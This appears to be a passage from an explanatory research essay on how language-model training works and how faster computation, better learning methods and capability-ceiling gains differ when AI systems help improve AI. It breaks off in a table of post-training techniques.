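# Faster Computation and Better Learning Algorithms in AI Self-Improvement

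## How is an AI model trained, and what can be improved?

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to improve AI. The systems write the programs that run a model's arithmetic on chips, and they search for better training methods. Some of the resulting improvements make the same training computation finish sooner or cost less. Others change how a model learns, so that it needs less arithmetic to reach the same performance, or performs better than the old method could with any practical amount of arithmetic. If better AI finds such improvements faster, progress might become self-reinforcing, and how far it goes may depend on which improvements AI finds.

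### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes text that a program has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training adjusts the parameters slightly, many times, until the predictions are good.

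Each training step uses a batch of text. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an online textbook from Google DeepMind, gives a batch size of about four million tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B. In the forward pass, the model processes the batch layer by layer and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss is a single number that measures the model's error, and it is lower when the model gave higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger. Finally, the optimizer, a rule for adjusting the parameters, uses these results to move each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes nearly four million steps at four million tokens per batch.

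Engineers can change almost any part of the training process. They can use faster chips, or rewrite a kernel (the small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices) so that it gives the same answer sooner. They can also lower the numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Sixteen bits is a common baseline, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes training with eight and four. Using fewer bits reduces memory use, traffic between chips and the time each multiplication takes. It also makes rounding coarser, which can make training unstable, so engineers lower the precision selectively.

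Developers also choose the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and connections. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. According to NVIDIA, recent mixture-of-experts models cost roughly a tenth as much to train as dense models of equal quality.

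The optimizer's learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and engineers usually lower it during a run according to a schedule. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that the schedule should match the length of the run. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be. Hoffmann and colleagues think this helped lead Kaplan's team to recommend growing models faster than their training data, advice that much of the field then followed.

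Developers also choose the training data, including which text to use, how much of it, and in what mixture. They choose the training objective too, which is what the loss measures. During pretraining, the first stage, the objective is to predict the next token. Post-training follows and uses other objectives. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts.

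### How long training takes

Researchers count training computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real-valued numbers. In the forward pass each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP, and the backward pass costs about twice as much, so 4. EleutherAI, a research group, accordingly gives the total for a run as 6 × parameters × tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that are active for each token count. The time then follows:

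$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

The peak rate is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if nothing slowed it down. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the program achieves.

Training Llama 3 70B takes 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's TPU v5p chip peaks at 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a single chip running at its peak would take 435 years. Austin and colleagues calculate that 8,960 chips at 40 percent utilisation would take about 44 days. At 20 percent utilisation, the same run would take about 88 days.

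Chips fall short of their peak speed mostly because they sit idle or do work other than the model's arithmetic. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split it over many chips, which must then exchange results at every step. NVIDIA reports that in designs like DeepSeek-V3, this exchange can take up to 60 percent of total training time before it is optimised. Starting a kernel also takes a fixed amount of time, so many small operations waste more time than a few large ones. Mixture-of-experts models lose more time this way than dense models do. Matrix multiplication takes about 70 percent of the running time of the dense Llama 3 405B, but under 50 percent of DeepSeek-V3's. An architecture that reduces arithmetic can thus make the remaining arithmetic harder to run at full speed, which offsets some of the time saved.

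Published utilisation figures vary widely. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for pretraining when running steadily, and 18 percent when the slow warm-up after each restart is included. *EngGPT2* (2026) also gives about 21 percent for pretraining, but well below 10 percent for post-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, likewise assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because much of it is text generation, which uses chips less fully than training does.

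These percentages are not strictly comparable. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of training in four bits, divides training speed by the chip's 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Its percentage therefore measures speed relative to that peak, not how much of the chip's 4-bit capacity is used.

### How good the trained model is

A run can finish early and still produce a poor model. To predict quality, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a curve to the final pretraining loss:

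$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the results. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and no amount of training removes it because nobody can be certain how a sentence will end. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's limited size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of a perfect predictor. B/Dᵇ is the loss added by limited training, since the model learns from a finite number of tokens and steps.

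*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants at E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With those values, using ten times as many parameters divides the second term by about 2.2, using ten times as many tokens divides the third by about 2.3, and neither changes E.

Two DeepMind models make the trade-off concrete. Gopher and Chinchilla had the same training budget in FLOP, but Chinchilla was four times smaller and trained on more than four times as much text. Putting their sizes into the curve gives:

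| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The gap of 0.03 amounts to a drop of about a seventh in the part of the figure that training can reduce, since no training can remove the other 1.82. Chinchilla also beat Gopher across a large range of tests, scoring more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The gain came from dividing the same budget better between size and data, and didn't require a faster chip.

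The constants are somewhat uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from the colours of dots in a published chart, and the standard error on their B is more than half the estimate. The original fit was worse because its fitting program stopped too early. The resulting curve implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla itself with 20. The corrected curve is consistent with 20. The constants also apply to only one training recipe, so a new architecture, optimizer or dataset requires a new fit.

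Forecasting with the curve is harder still. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that its predictions get worse as the gap widens between the small runs used to fit it and the large run being predicted. Researchers still use the curve, and it appears in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) with little change. It is a good guide to how model size and data trade off in pretraining, but it does not cover post-training.

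The A in this loss curve is a fitted constant. Economists who study AI self-improvement also use the letter A, but for algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. A better learning method might well shrink the fitted constant while raising algorithmic efficiency.

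### When AI does the improving

People used to make all of these changes themselves. In November 2026 Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told prospective investors that the company's Mythos model had got its Claude models running on AMD chips in three days, with almost no human help. Claude wrote or adapted almost all the kernels. Bringing in a new type of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months, according to the transcript Simon Willison posted on his weblog (2026). Brown, whose company was selling shares at the time, also forecast that Claude would discover, entirely by itself and at a growing rate, methods that cut the computation needed to train a given model.

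These improvements help with more than the model a company releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024, and about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A faster kernel or a better learning method can therefore make research cheaper too, which is one way a feedback loop can work, with AI improving the research used to develop better AI.

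The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

The last step does not follow as it stands. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so that each generation of machines is more intelligent than the one before but faces a harder problem. The loop may also stall because it lacks something that intelligence alone does not supply, such as chips to run experiments on. Whether an explosion follows depends on how strong the feedback is, which the researchers express as a mathematical condition in their models.

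Many writers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s, but they disagree about how much feedback it takes. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have collected the competing definitions. Some people, including Elon Musk, use the term whenever a model's abilities help to make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people, which the company said in June 2026 had not yet happened. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that essay, was less strict in his own newsletter the same month. According to Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Clark described both a "maximalist" version and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity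 of AI labs grows at a compounding rate.

Usage also differs on what does the improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts any research arrangement, including one with humans in it, in which one round of improvements adds to the capacity for the next. This is broader than the program rewriting its own code that the phrase suggests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats better code and designs as the narrowest version, and adds improvement through data and through dividing labour among many AI agents.

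The question here is whether AI progress could become a self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as progress that AI systems keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training chips. A company could hand all of its research to AI and still see progress slow down if each discovery made the next one much harder to find. Progress could also accelerate by itself without full automation, while a fixed number of people continued to choose which experiments to run.

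## What separates running a computation faster from learning better?

A change to training can affect how many days a given number of FLOP takes on a set of chips, which the time formula gives. It can also affect the quality of the model those FLOP produce, which the loss curve gives. Together, the two formulas give three kinds of gain.

A throughput gain makes the same computation finish sooner or cost less without changing the resulting model. In the time formula, total FLOP stays the same while utilisation or the usable peak rate goes up. A well-known example is FlashAttention, a kernel for the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the advances that cut running time without changing the number of FLOP.

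A compute-efficiency gain comes from a changed learning method that reaches the same performance with fewer FLOP. In the loss curve, A and B shrink or the exponents a and b grow. Small changes in A and B are worth a lot. When a developer divides a training budget C well between model size and data, the part of the loss that training can reduce is proportional to

$$C^{-ab/(a+b)} \approx C^{-0.18}$$

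using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. If a new method lowers both A and B by 5 percent, the old method needs about 1.33 times as much computation to match it. Researchers call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain, and some multiply it by training computation to get "effective compute".

The ratio can depend on the size of the run, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old method with C. They measured a ratio of 1.67 for the optimizer AdamW over the older SGD, and found little difference in how fast the loss fell as budgets grew. Loss falls faster with budget for the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, than for the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's ratio over the LSTM was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one.

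A new method produces a capability-ceiling gain when it reaches performance that the old method would not reach with any practical amount of computation. Lower loss is better, so a ceiling on performance appears in the loss curve as a floor, E. Better architectures do not seem to lower E. Gundlach and colleagues fitted E for an LSTM, a 2017-style Transformer and a modern Transformer, and got about 1.9 each time, which is consistent with E being a property of the text.

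When training text is scarce, a better learning method can lower the limit that loss approaches as computation grows, because a larger model cannot make up for all the missing data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. As they enlarged a single model, its loss approached 3.43. When they instead averaged the predictions of more and more separately trained models of 300 million parameters, the loss approached 3.34. Both limits are extrapolations, but an average of just three models already had a loss below 3.43.

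Developers can also change what the model learns. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the loss curve for next-token prediction, including its irreducible loss E, no longer measures success.

### Three tests

Three questions, asked in order, sort most improvements.

An improvement is a throughput gain if it leaves the trained model the same. A reasonable standard for "the same" is that models trained with the old and new versions differ no more than two models trained with the old version from different random starting parameters do. Requiring them to match to the last digit would be too strict, because a new kernel may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently.

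A new method improves compute efficiency if it reaches the same score as the old one with fewer FLOP. The comparison has to use the same test for both methods and count arithmetic operations rather than hours, since a difference in hours could come from the chips or the kernels.

**Does it reach a score that the old method cannot?** If so, it is a capability-ceiling gain. The compute-equivalent gain is then undefined, because no amount of computation would let the old method reach that score. Gundlach and colleagues note that this can happen where the old method has levelled off.

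It is hard to show that an algorithm "cannot" do something, and "practical" in the definition is open to argument. Extending the fitted curves suggests that an LSTM would need about 20,000 times as much computation to match a Transformer run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The LSTM's curve has no ceiling at that point, but nobody could afford the run. A large enough compute-efficiency gain can therefore work like a capability-ceiling gain. The 20,000 figure is shaky because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which, according to the research group Epoch AI, went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷.

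### One training run, improved three times

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens. The run takes 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹²). On 1,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilisation, it lasts 28.9 days. The loss curve predicts a final loss of 1.96.

An engineer now rewrites a kernel that accounts for a tenth of the running time, making it 20 percent faster. The kernel's share falls to 0.1 / 1.2, or 8.3 percent of the original running time, and the rest is unchanged. This shortens the whole run by 1.7 percent, or about half a day, and raises utilisation to 40.7 percent. It is a throughput gain because the FLOP count and the model stay the same.

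Next, a researcher finds an optimizer that reaches the same loss in 30 percent fewer steps, with the same amount of computation per step. The run now needs 7 × 10²³ FLOP and takes 19.9 days. This has the same effect on the loss curve as a 12 percent reduction in B. The change fails the first test because the new optimizer finds different parameters than the old one would have. It passes the second, with a compute-equivalent gain of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The developer could also keep the original number of steps and reach a slightly lower loss of about 1.95. The old optimizer could have reached that loss too, by training on 1.43 times as many tokens.

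Finally, the developer adds reinforcement learning on hard programming problems as a new training objective. Suppose this stage uses 10²³ FLOP and, as is common in reinforcement learning, runs at a lower utilisation, here 20 percent, so it adds 5.8 days. Suppose also that the model solved 20 percent of a set of difficult problems before this stage and solves 60 percent after it, while further next-token training would have levelled off at 30 percent. The new objective then gives a capability-ceiling gain, even though it increases both FLOP and training time.

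| Version of the run | Total FLOP | Days | Pretraining loss | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 × 10²³ | 28.9 | 1.96 | 20% |
| With the faster kernel | 10 × 10²³ | 28.5 | 1.96 | 20% |
| With the new optimizer as well | 7 × 10²³ | 19.9 | 1.96 | 20% |
| With the new objective as well | 8 × 10²³ | 25.7 | No longer the measure | 60% |

The scores are invented, and the conclusion depends on next-token training leveling off at 30 percent. If more of that training would eventually have reached 60 percent with a practical amount of compute, the new objective would be a compute-efficiency gain. A higher score after reinforcement learning does not show which kind of gain occurred unless we also know what score the old method would have reached.

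### Hard cases

Real improvements are often hard to classify as either faster computation or better learning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a model that combines five such techniques: four-bit arithmetic, a mixture of experts, filtered data, distillation and speculative decoding.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who says he is no expert on the subject, instead sorts improvements mostly by what engineers changed. He groups low precision, FlashAttention and speculative decoding as "optimizations" and puts data and distillation in a separate category. These categories are convenient for describing engineers' work, but techniques in the same category can affect the trained model quite differently.

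#### Low-precision arithmetic

Four-bit training performs the same multiplications with less precise numbers. NVIDIA's recent chips multiply matrices in four bits at four to six times their 16-bit rate, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025). A whole training run speeds up by less. *Quartet II* (2026) reports training a small model at 1.85 times the 16-bit speed, with about 60 percent of the time spent on operations that the four-bit method didn't change.

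Training in four bits appears to raise throughput, but it doesn't produce quite the same model. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in four bits and again in eight. The four-bit loss was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, the best four-bit version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ended 0.87 percent above the 16-bit run, and another ended 2.88 percent above it. NVIDIA also continued training copies of the partly trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in 16 bits for comparison, and the average gap was below 0.4 percent.

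NVIDIA's two 12-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, at 62.58 and 62.62 percent. The four-bit model was about three points worse at coding, which NVIDIA suspects is partly noise. The gaps in loss matter more than their size suggests, because most of the loss is the irreducible E. On the curve in the worked example, using about a quarter fewer FLOP with the same method would raise the loss by 0.4 percent, and using about two thirds fewer would raise it by 1.5 percent. The curve's constants come from a different training recipe, so this is only a rough guide, but a four-bit run that is 1.85 times as fast might lose a good part of its advantage to the higher loss.

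Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, offer a way to describe the damage. They trained 465 small models at different precisions and found that using fewer bits works like having fewer parameters. For the precision of the parameters alone, their fit replaces N in the loss curve with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,(1 - e^{-P/\gamma})$$

where P is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. Low precision thus raises the peak rate in the time formula and also raises the size term A/Nᵃ in the loss curve. It is a throughput gain with a compute-efficiency loss attached, and the honest way to report it is as the time needed to reach equal quality.

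Byrnes points out that four-bit training is faster only on chips that support it. The speedup could therefore be credited to better hardware or to better algorithms, and an estimate that includes it under both counts it twice.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, need less arithmetic but are harder to run at full speed. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token with a dense model that has 6.1 billion parameters. After each was trained on a trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower loss and had used less than a seventh of the FLOP. This is clearly a compute-efficiency gain, though its size is disputed. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on earlier comparisons, put it at no more than a factor of about two. Scale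 and design may explain part of the difference, since Tian and colleagues found that the advantage grows with the training budget and the share of experts left idle.

The saving in time is smaller. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) separates the two effects:

$$\frac{\text{chip-hours, experts}}{\text{chip-hours, dense}} = \frac{\text{FLOP, experts}}{\text{FLOP, dense}} \times \frac{\text{throughput, dense}}{\text{throughput, experts}}$$

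Throughput here means the useful FLOP that a chip completes in an hour. If a mixture-of-experts model needs a seventh of the FLOP but runs at half the throughput, it reduces chip-hours 3.5-fold rather than sevenfold. Adding experts can lengthen each step even when the arithmetic stays the same. *EMO* (2026) reports that going from 8 to 128 experts made each step 1.08 times as long with 1.1 billion active parameters, and 1.72 times as long with four billion. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, exchanging data between chips can take up 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time, but this falls to around 20 percent when fast links join all the chips involved.

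#### Data filtering

Filtering removes poor text from the training data, so more of the training FLOP go to better examples. The gain is hard to measure because E depends on the text. A model trained and tested on tidy, predictable prose can have a lower loss without being more capable, so the second test needs a score from outside the training data, such as an exam result.

A change to a model's training data can have different compute-equivalent gains on different benchmarks. When NVIDIA added synthetic questions, modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks, to the data for a Nemotron model, the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. Its average score in mathematics rose only from 87.6 to 87.9.

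Filtering alone is usually a compute-efficiency gain, because the original text already contained everything in the filtered text, and a model trained longer on the original could have learned much of it. New data raises the capability ceiling if it contains knowledge that the old data lacked, because no amount of training on the old data would supply that knowledge.

#### Distillation

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's early language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent as much computation.

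Whether that is a thirtyfold gain depends on whether one counts the computation used to train BERT. Someone who already has BERT needs only the 3 percent, but someone starting from nothing has to train BERT first and needs 103 percent. If BERT teaches ten such students, its training adds 10 percent to each, for a total of 13 percent per student. The same question applies to current models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models that each learned from the next-larger Nemotron 3 model for a trillion tokens. A figure for the student's training alone would leave out much of the computation used to produce it.

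Distillation can also pass the third test. Kim and colleagues distilled eight of their 300-million-parameter models into one of the same size. The student kept 83 percent of the improvement from averaging, and its loss was below 3.43, the lowest they had estimated a single model of any size could reach with ordinary training on the same small amount of text.

#### Speculative decoding

A language model normally generates one token at a time. In speculative decoding, a faster draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass, keeping the guesses before the first one it rejects. With the standard rule for accepting guesses, each possible output is as likely as it would be if the main model had worked alone, so speculative decoding improves throughput, not the model's predictions.

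Speculative decoding speeds up text generation even though it uses more FLOP. The draft model does extra work, and the main model spends some computation on proposed tokens that it rejects. Generation still takes less time because a chip producing one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. Speculative decoding does not speed up ordinary pretraining, where the text already exists, but it does shorten reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its own attempts.

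### When one discovery belongs to two kinds

The draft can come from the main model itself. In multi-token prediction, developers train a model to predict several future tokens at each position instead of only the next one. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that this raised benchmark scores by about 2.4 percent on average in a model with eight billion active parameters, with very little extra arithmetic. The model learned more from nearly the same FLOP, so this is at least a compute-efficiency gain. The extra predictions also serve as drafts for speculative decoding, and the model accepted about 97 percent of the first two drafted tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports an average accepted stretch of 3.45 tokens for a later model. One change to the training objective therefore improves learning and speeds up generation, and the two effects need to be measured separately.

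A gain in speed can also be traded for better learning. NVIDIA's LatentMoE design compresses the data before sending it to the experts, which cuts both the traffic between chips and the parameters loaded for each expert, typically by a factor of about four. NVIDIA could have used this to run the model faster, but instead it increased the number of experts from 128, with 6 active for each token, to 512, with 22 active. With the same number of active parameters and the same trillion tokens of training, the score on MMLU-Pro rose from 48.3 to 52.9 percent.

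## Does counting everything as effective compute erase the difference?

A developer that halves the cost of a training run can spend the saving on a larger run. If a faster kernel and a better optimizer both lead to the same larger model, effective compute might be enough to describe both, and the distinctions drawn so far would have no practical importance.

Economic models of AI self-improvement often treat capability as depending on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training computation (T).

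The earlier run of 10²⁴ FLOP, on 1,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation, ends at a loss of 1.962. The developer could double T without lengthening the run, either by raising utilisation to 80 percent with better kernels or by buying another 1,000 chips. The loss curve then predicts 1.945, if the developer divides the larger budget well between parameters and tokens. A learning method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 would instead double A and leave T unchanged. By the definition of the gain, the loss would again be 1.945, so nobody could tell from the loss which of the three changes had been made.

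It hardly matters which factor a gain is counted in, as long as it is counted only once. Cunningham and colleagues define A by the computation that a given capability requires. A faster kernel doesn't change that amount, but they also give kernel efficiency as an example of what raises A. One measure they suggest for A is the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They estimate that this time fell 700-fold by 2026. Faster kernels and better learning can both shorten it.

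The view is convenient, and there is also evidence for it. Capability has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation over many orders of magnitude, so each doubling has added about the same amount. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues use implies about 4.5 points per doubling on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If a doubling of A is also worth 4.5 points, a theory of self-improvement only has to include the growth rate of the product. A capability-ceiling gain would then just be a very large efficiency gain.

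### When a new method changes the slope

On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training computation, a learning method appears as a rising line. A scale-independent improvement shifts the line to the left, so a twofold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP is still a twofold gain at 10²⁵. The product A × T describes this case correctly. A scale-dependent improvement changes the line's slope, so the gain depends on the amount of training computation.

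Suppose a new method performs exactly as well as the old one at 10²¹ FLOP, and its line is 10 percent steeper.

| Computation used with the new method (FLOP) | Computation the old method needs to match it (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.63 |
| 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 1.0 |
| 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| 10²⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 |

A researcher who tested the method at 10¹⁹ FLOP would reject it. A developer who adopted it at 10²³ and then scaled up to 10²⁷ would see the gain grow from 1.6 to 4.0 without discovering anything further. If the developer's supply of chips stopped growing, the gain would stay at 1.6. More chips and a better method are no longer substitutes here, because the number of chips determines how much the method helps.

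Even the gain at a single budget becomes ambiguous. The old method needs 2.5 times as much computation to match the new method's run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the old method's own run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses only 2.3 times as much as the new method needs to match it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) noted in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that these two definitions can differ if the gain varies with scale.

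An algorithmic improvement can also become less useful as compute grows. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, cites a study in which filtering the training data helped when compute was limited but helped less as compute increased, until it was best not to filter at all.

Tilts are easy to mistake for a stream of discoveries because nobody observes A directly. Researchers usually calculate it as the part of capability growth that training computation does not explain, so any error in the formula ends up in A. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments found a steeper line for the Transformer than for the LSTM, imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, identical in method, each trained with more computation than the last. Algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when these models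 are measured against an LSTM, even though the series contains no new ideas. It doesn't grow at all when they are measured against an ordinary dense Transformer. That zero assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant advantage over dense ones, which the results of Tian and colleagues put in doubt.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the simple formula, capability = A × T, is misspecified, and offer an extreme alternative:

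$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here C is capability. With A at 50 and T at 100, in arbitrary units, C is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles C to 10,000, as the simple formula A × T predicts. Doubling A again, to 200, leaves C unchanged because the developer lacks the computation to use the better algorithm. If T also doubles to 200, C quadruples to 40,000. This formula is only an illustration, and real progress presumably lies somewhere between it and the simple one. But it shows that an economist could describe the past correctly with A × T and still be badly wrong about a future in which AI improves the algorithms while the chips stay fixed.

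### How a capability index treats the slope

The usual response to this problem is to assume it away, openly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out to put models from different years on one scale. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number for each model, and their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. To estimate algorithmic progress they then related capability to training computation F:

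$$C = k \log F + b$$

The slope k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), since models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in computation. Their average was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b for the leading models of each period rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

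Estimates across the three families ran from 1 to 50, and much of that spread comes from the slope, k. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain Llama 3.1's low slope and distrust it. If it is accurate, the newest of the three Meta recipes gained less from extra computation than the older ones did, but with four models in each family, the low slope may well be noise.

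In an appendix, they consider what would happen if progress changed k instead of b. The capability that better algorithms add at a fixed budget would then depend on the size of the budget, and could be much larger for a developer with more chips. They note that this matters for any scenario in which AI improves software while the amount of computation stays fixed. They left the question open because testing it would take frontier models trained at very different scales, which they did not have. The estimated factor of 6 therefore assumes that progress has changed only b.

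### When savings cannot buy a better model

The idea of effective compute also depends on a developer being able to turn any saving into a worthwhile larger run. This isn't possible if something other than computation is scarce.

Suppose the developer in the worked example has no more text than the 1.67 trillion tokens it has already used. It can then use extra computation only to train a larger model. On the same loss curve, ten times the computation lowers the loss to 1.922, compared with 1.914 if more text were available. A hundred times the computation lowers it to 1.905 instead of 1.882. No amount of computation gets the loss below 1.890, a level that about a 52-fold increase would reach if text were plentiful.

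Faster kernels and more chips both run into this limit, but a better learning method may not. If the improved optimizer in the worked example learns more from each token, and so cuts B in the loss curve by 12 percent, it lowers the floor from 1.890 to 1.882, which no kernel can do. The curve assumes fresh text. Developers can get more out of old text, for instance by averaging several models, as Kim and colleagues did, but that is also a change of method. How scarce data will become is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck, but they also cite a 2024 argument that most algorithmic progress makes data go further. If that argument is right, better learning methods can relieve a data shortage that faster computation cannot.

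Time can also run short. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another. Suppose a step takes at least two seconds, no matter how many chips are used. A 90-day run then has room for about 3.9 million steps, roughly what Llama 3 70B needed. More chips could process a larger batch or a larger model in each step, but they could not fit in more steps. A kernel that cut each step to one second would double the number of steps that fit, and an optimizer that needed half as many steps would be just as useful. In this case faster kernels and better learning remain interchangeable, but extra chips cannot substitute for either.

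Whether faster computation and better learning algorithms can replace each other therefore depends on what the developer lacks. The difference between them matters a great deal when data is scarce, but much less when time is scarce.

### Post-training on the same scale

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad attempt to express improvements after pretraining as compute-equivalent gains. Their category of "post-training enhancements" is wider than post-training because it includes better prompts and programs that organise a model's work, neither of which involves training. They used published results rather than new experiments, looking for cases where a technique let a smaller model beat a larger one. For instance, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model improved more on a set of school mathematics problems from being prompted to reason step by step than from growing to 540 billion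 parameters. Both sizes trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one used about 9 times as much computation, which makes the compute-equivalent gain about 9.

Most of the techniques examined had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computation per answer |
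|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 in mathematics and factual questions, none in translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
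| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

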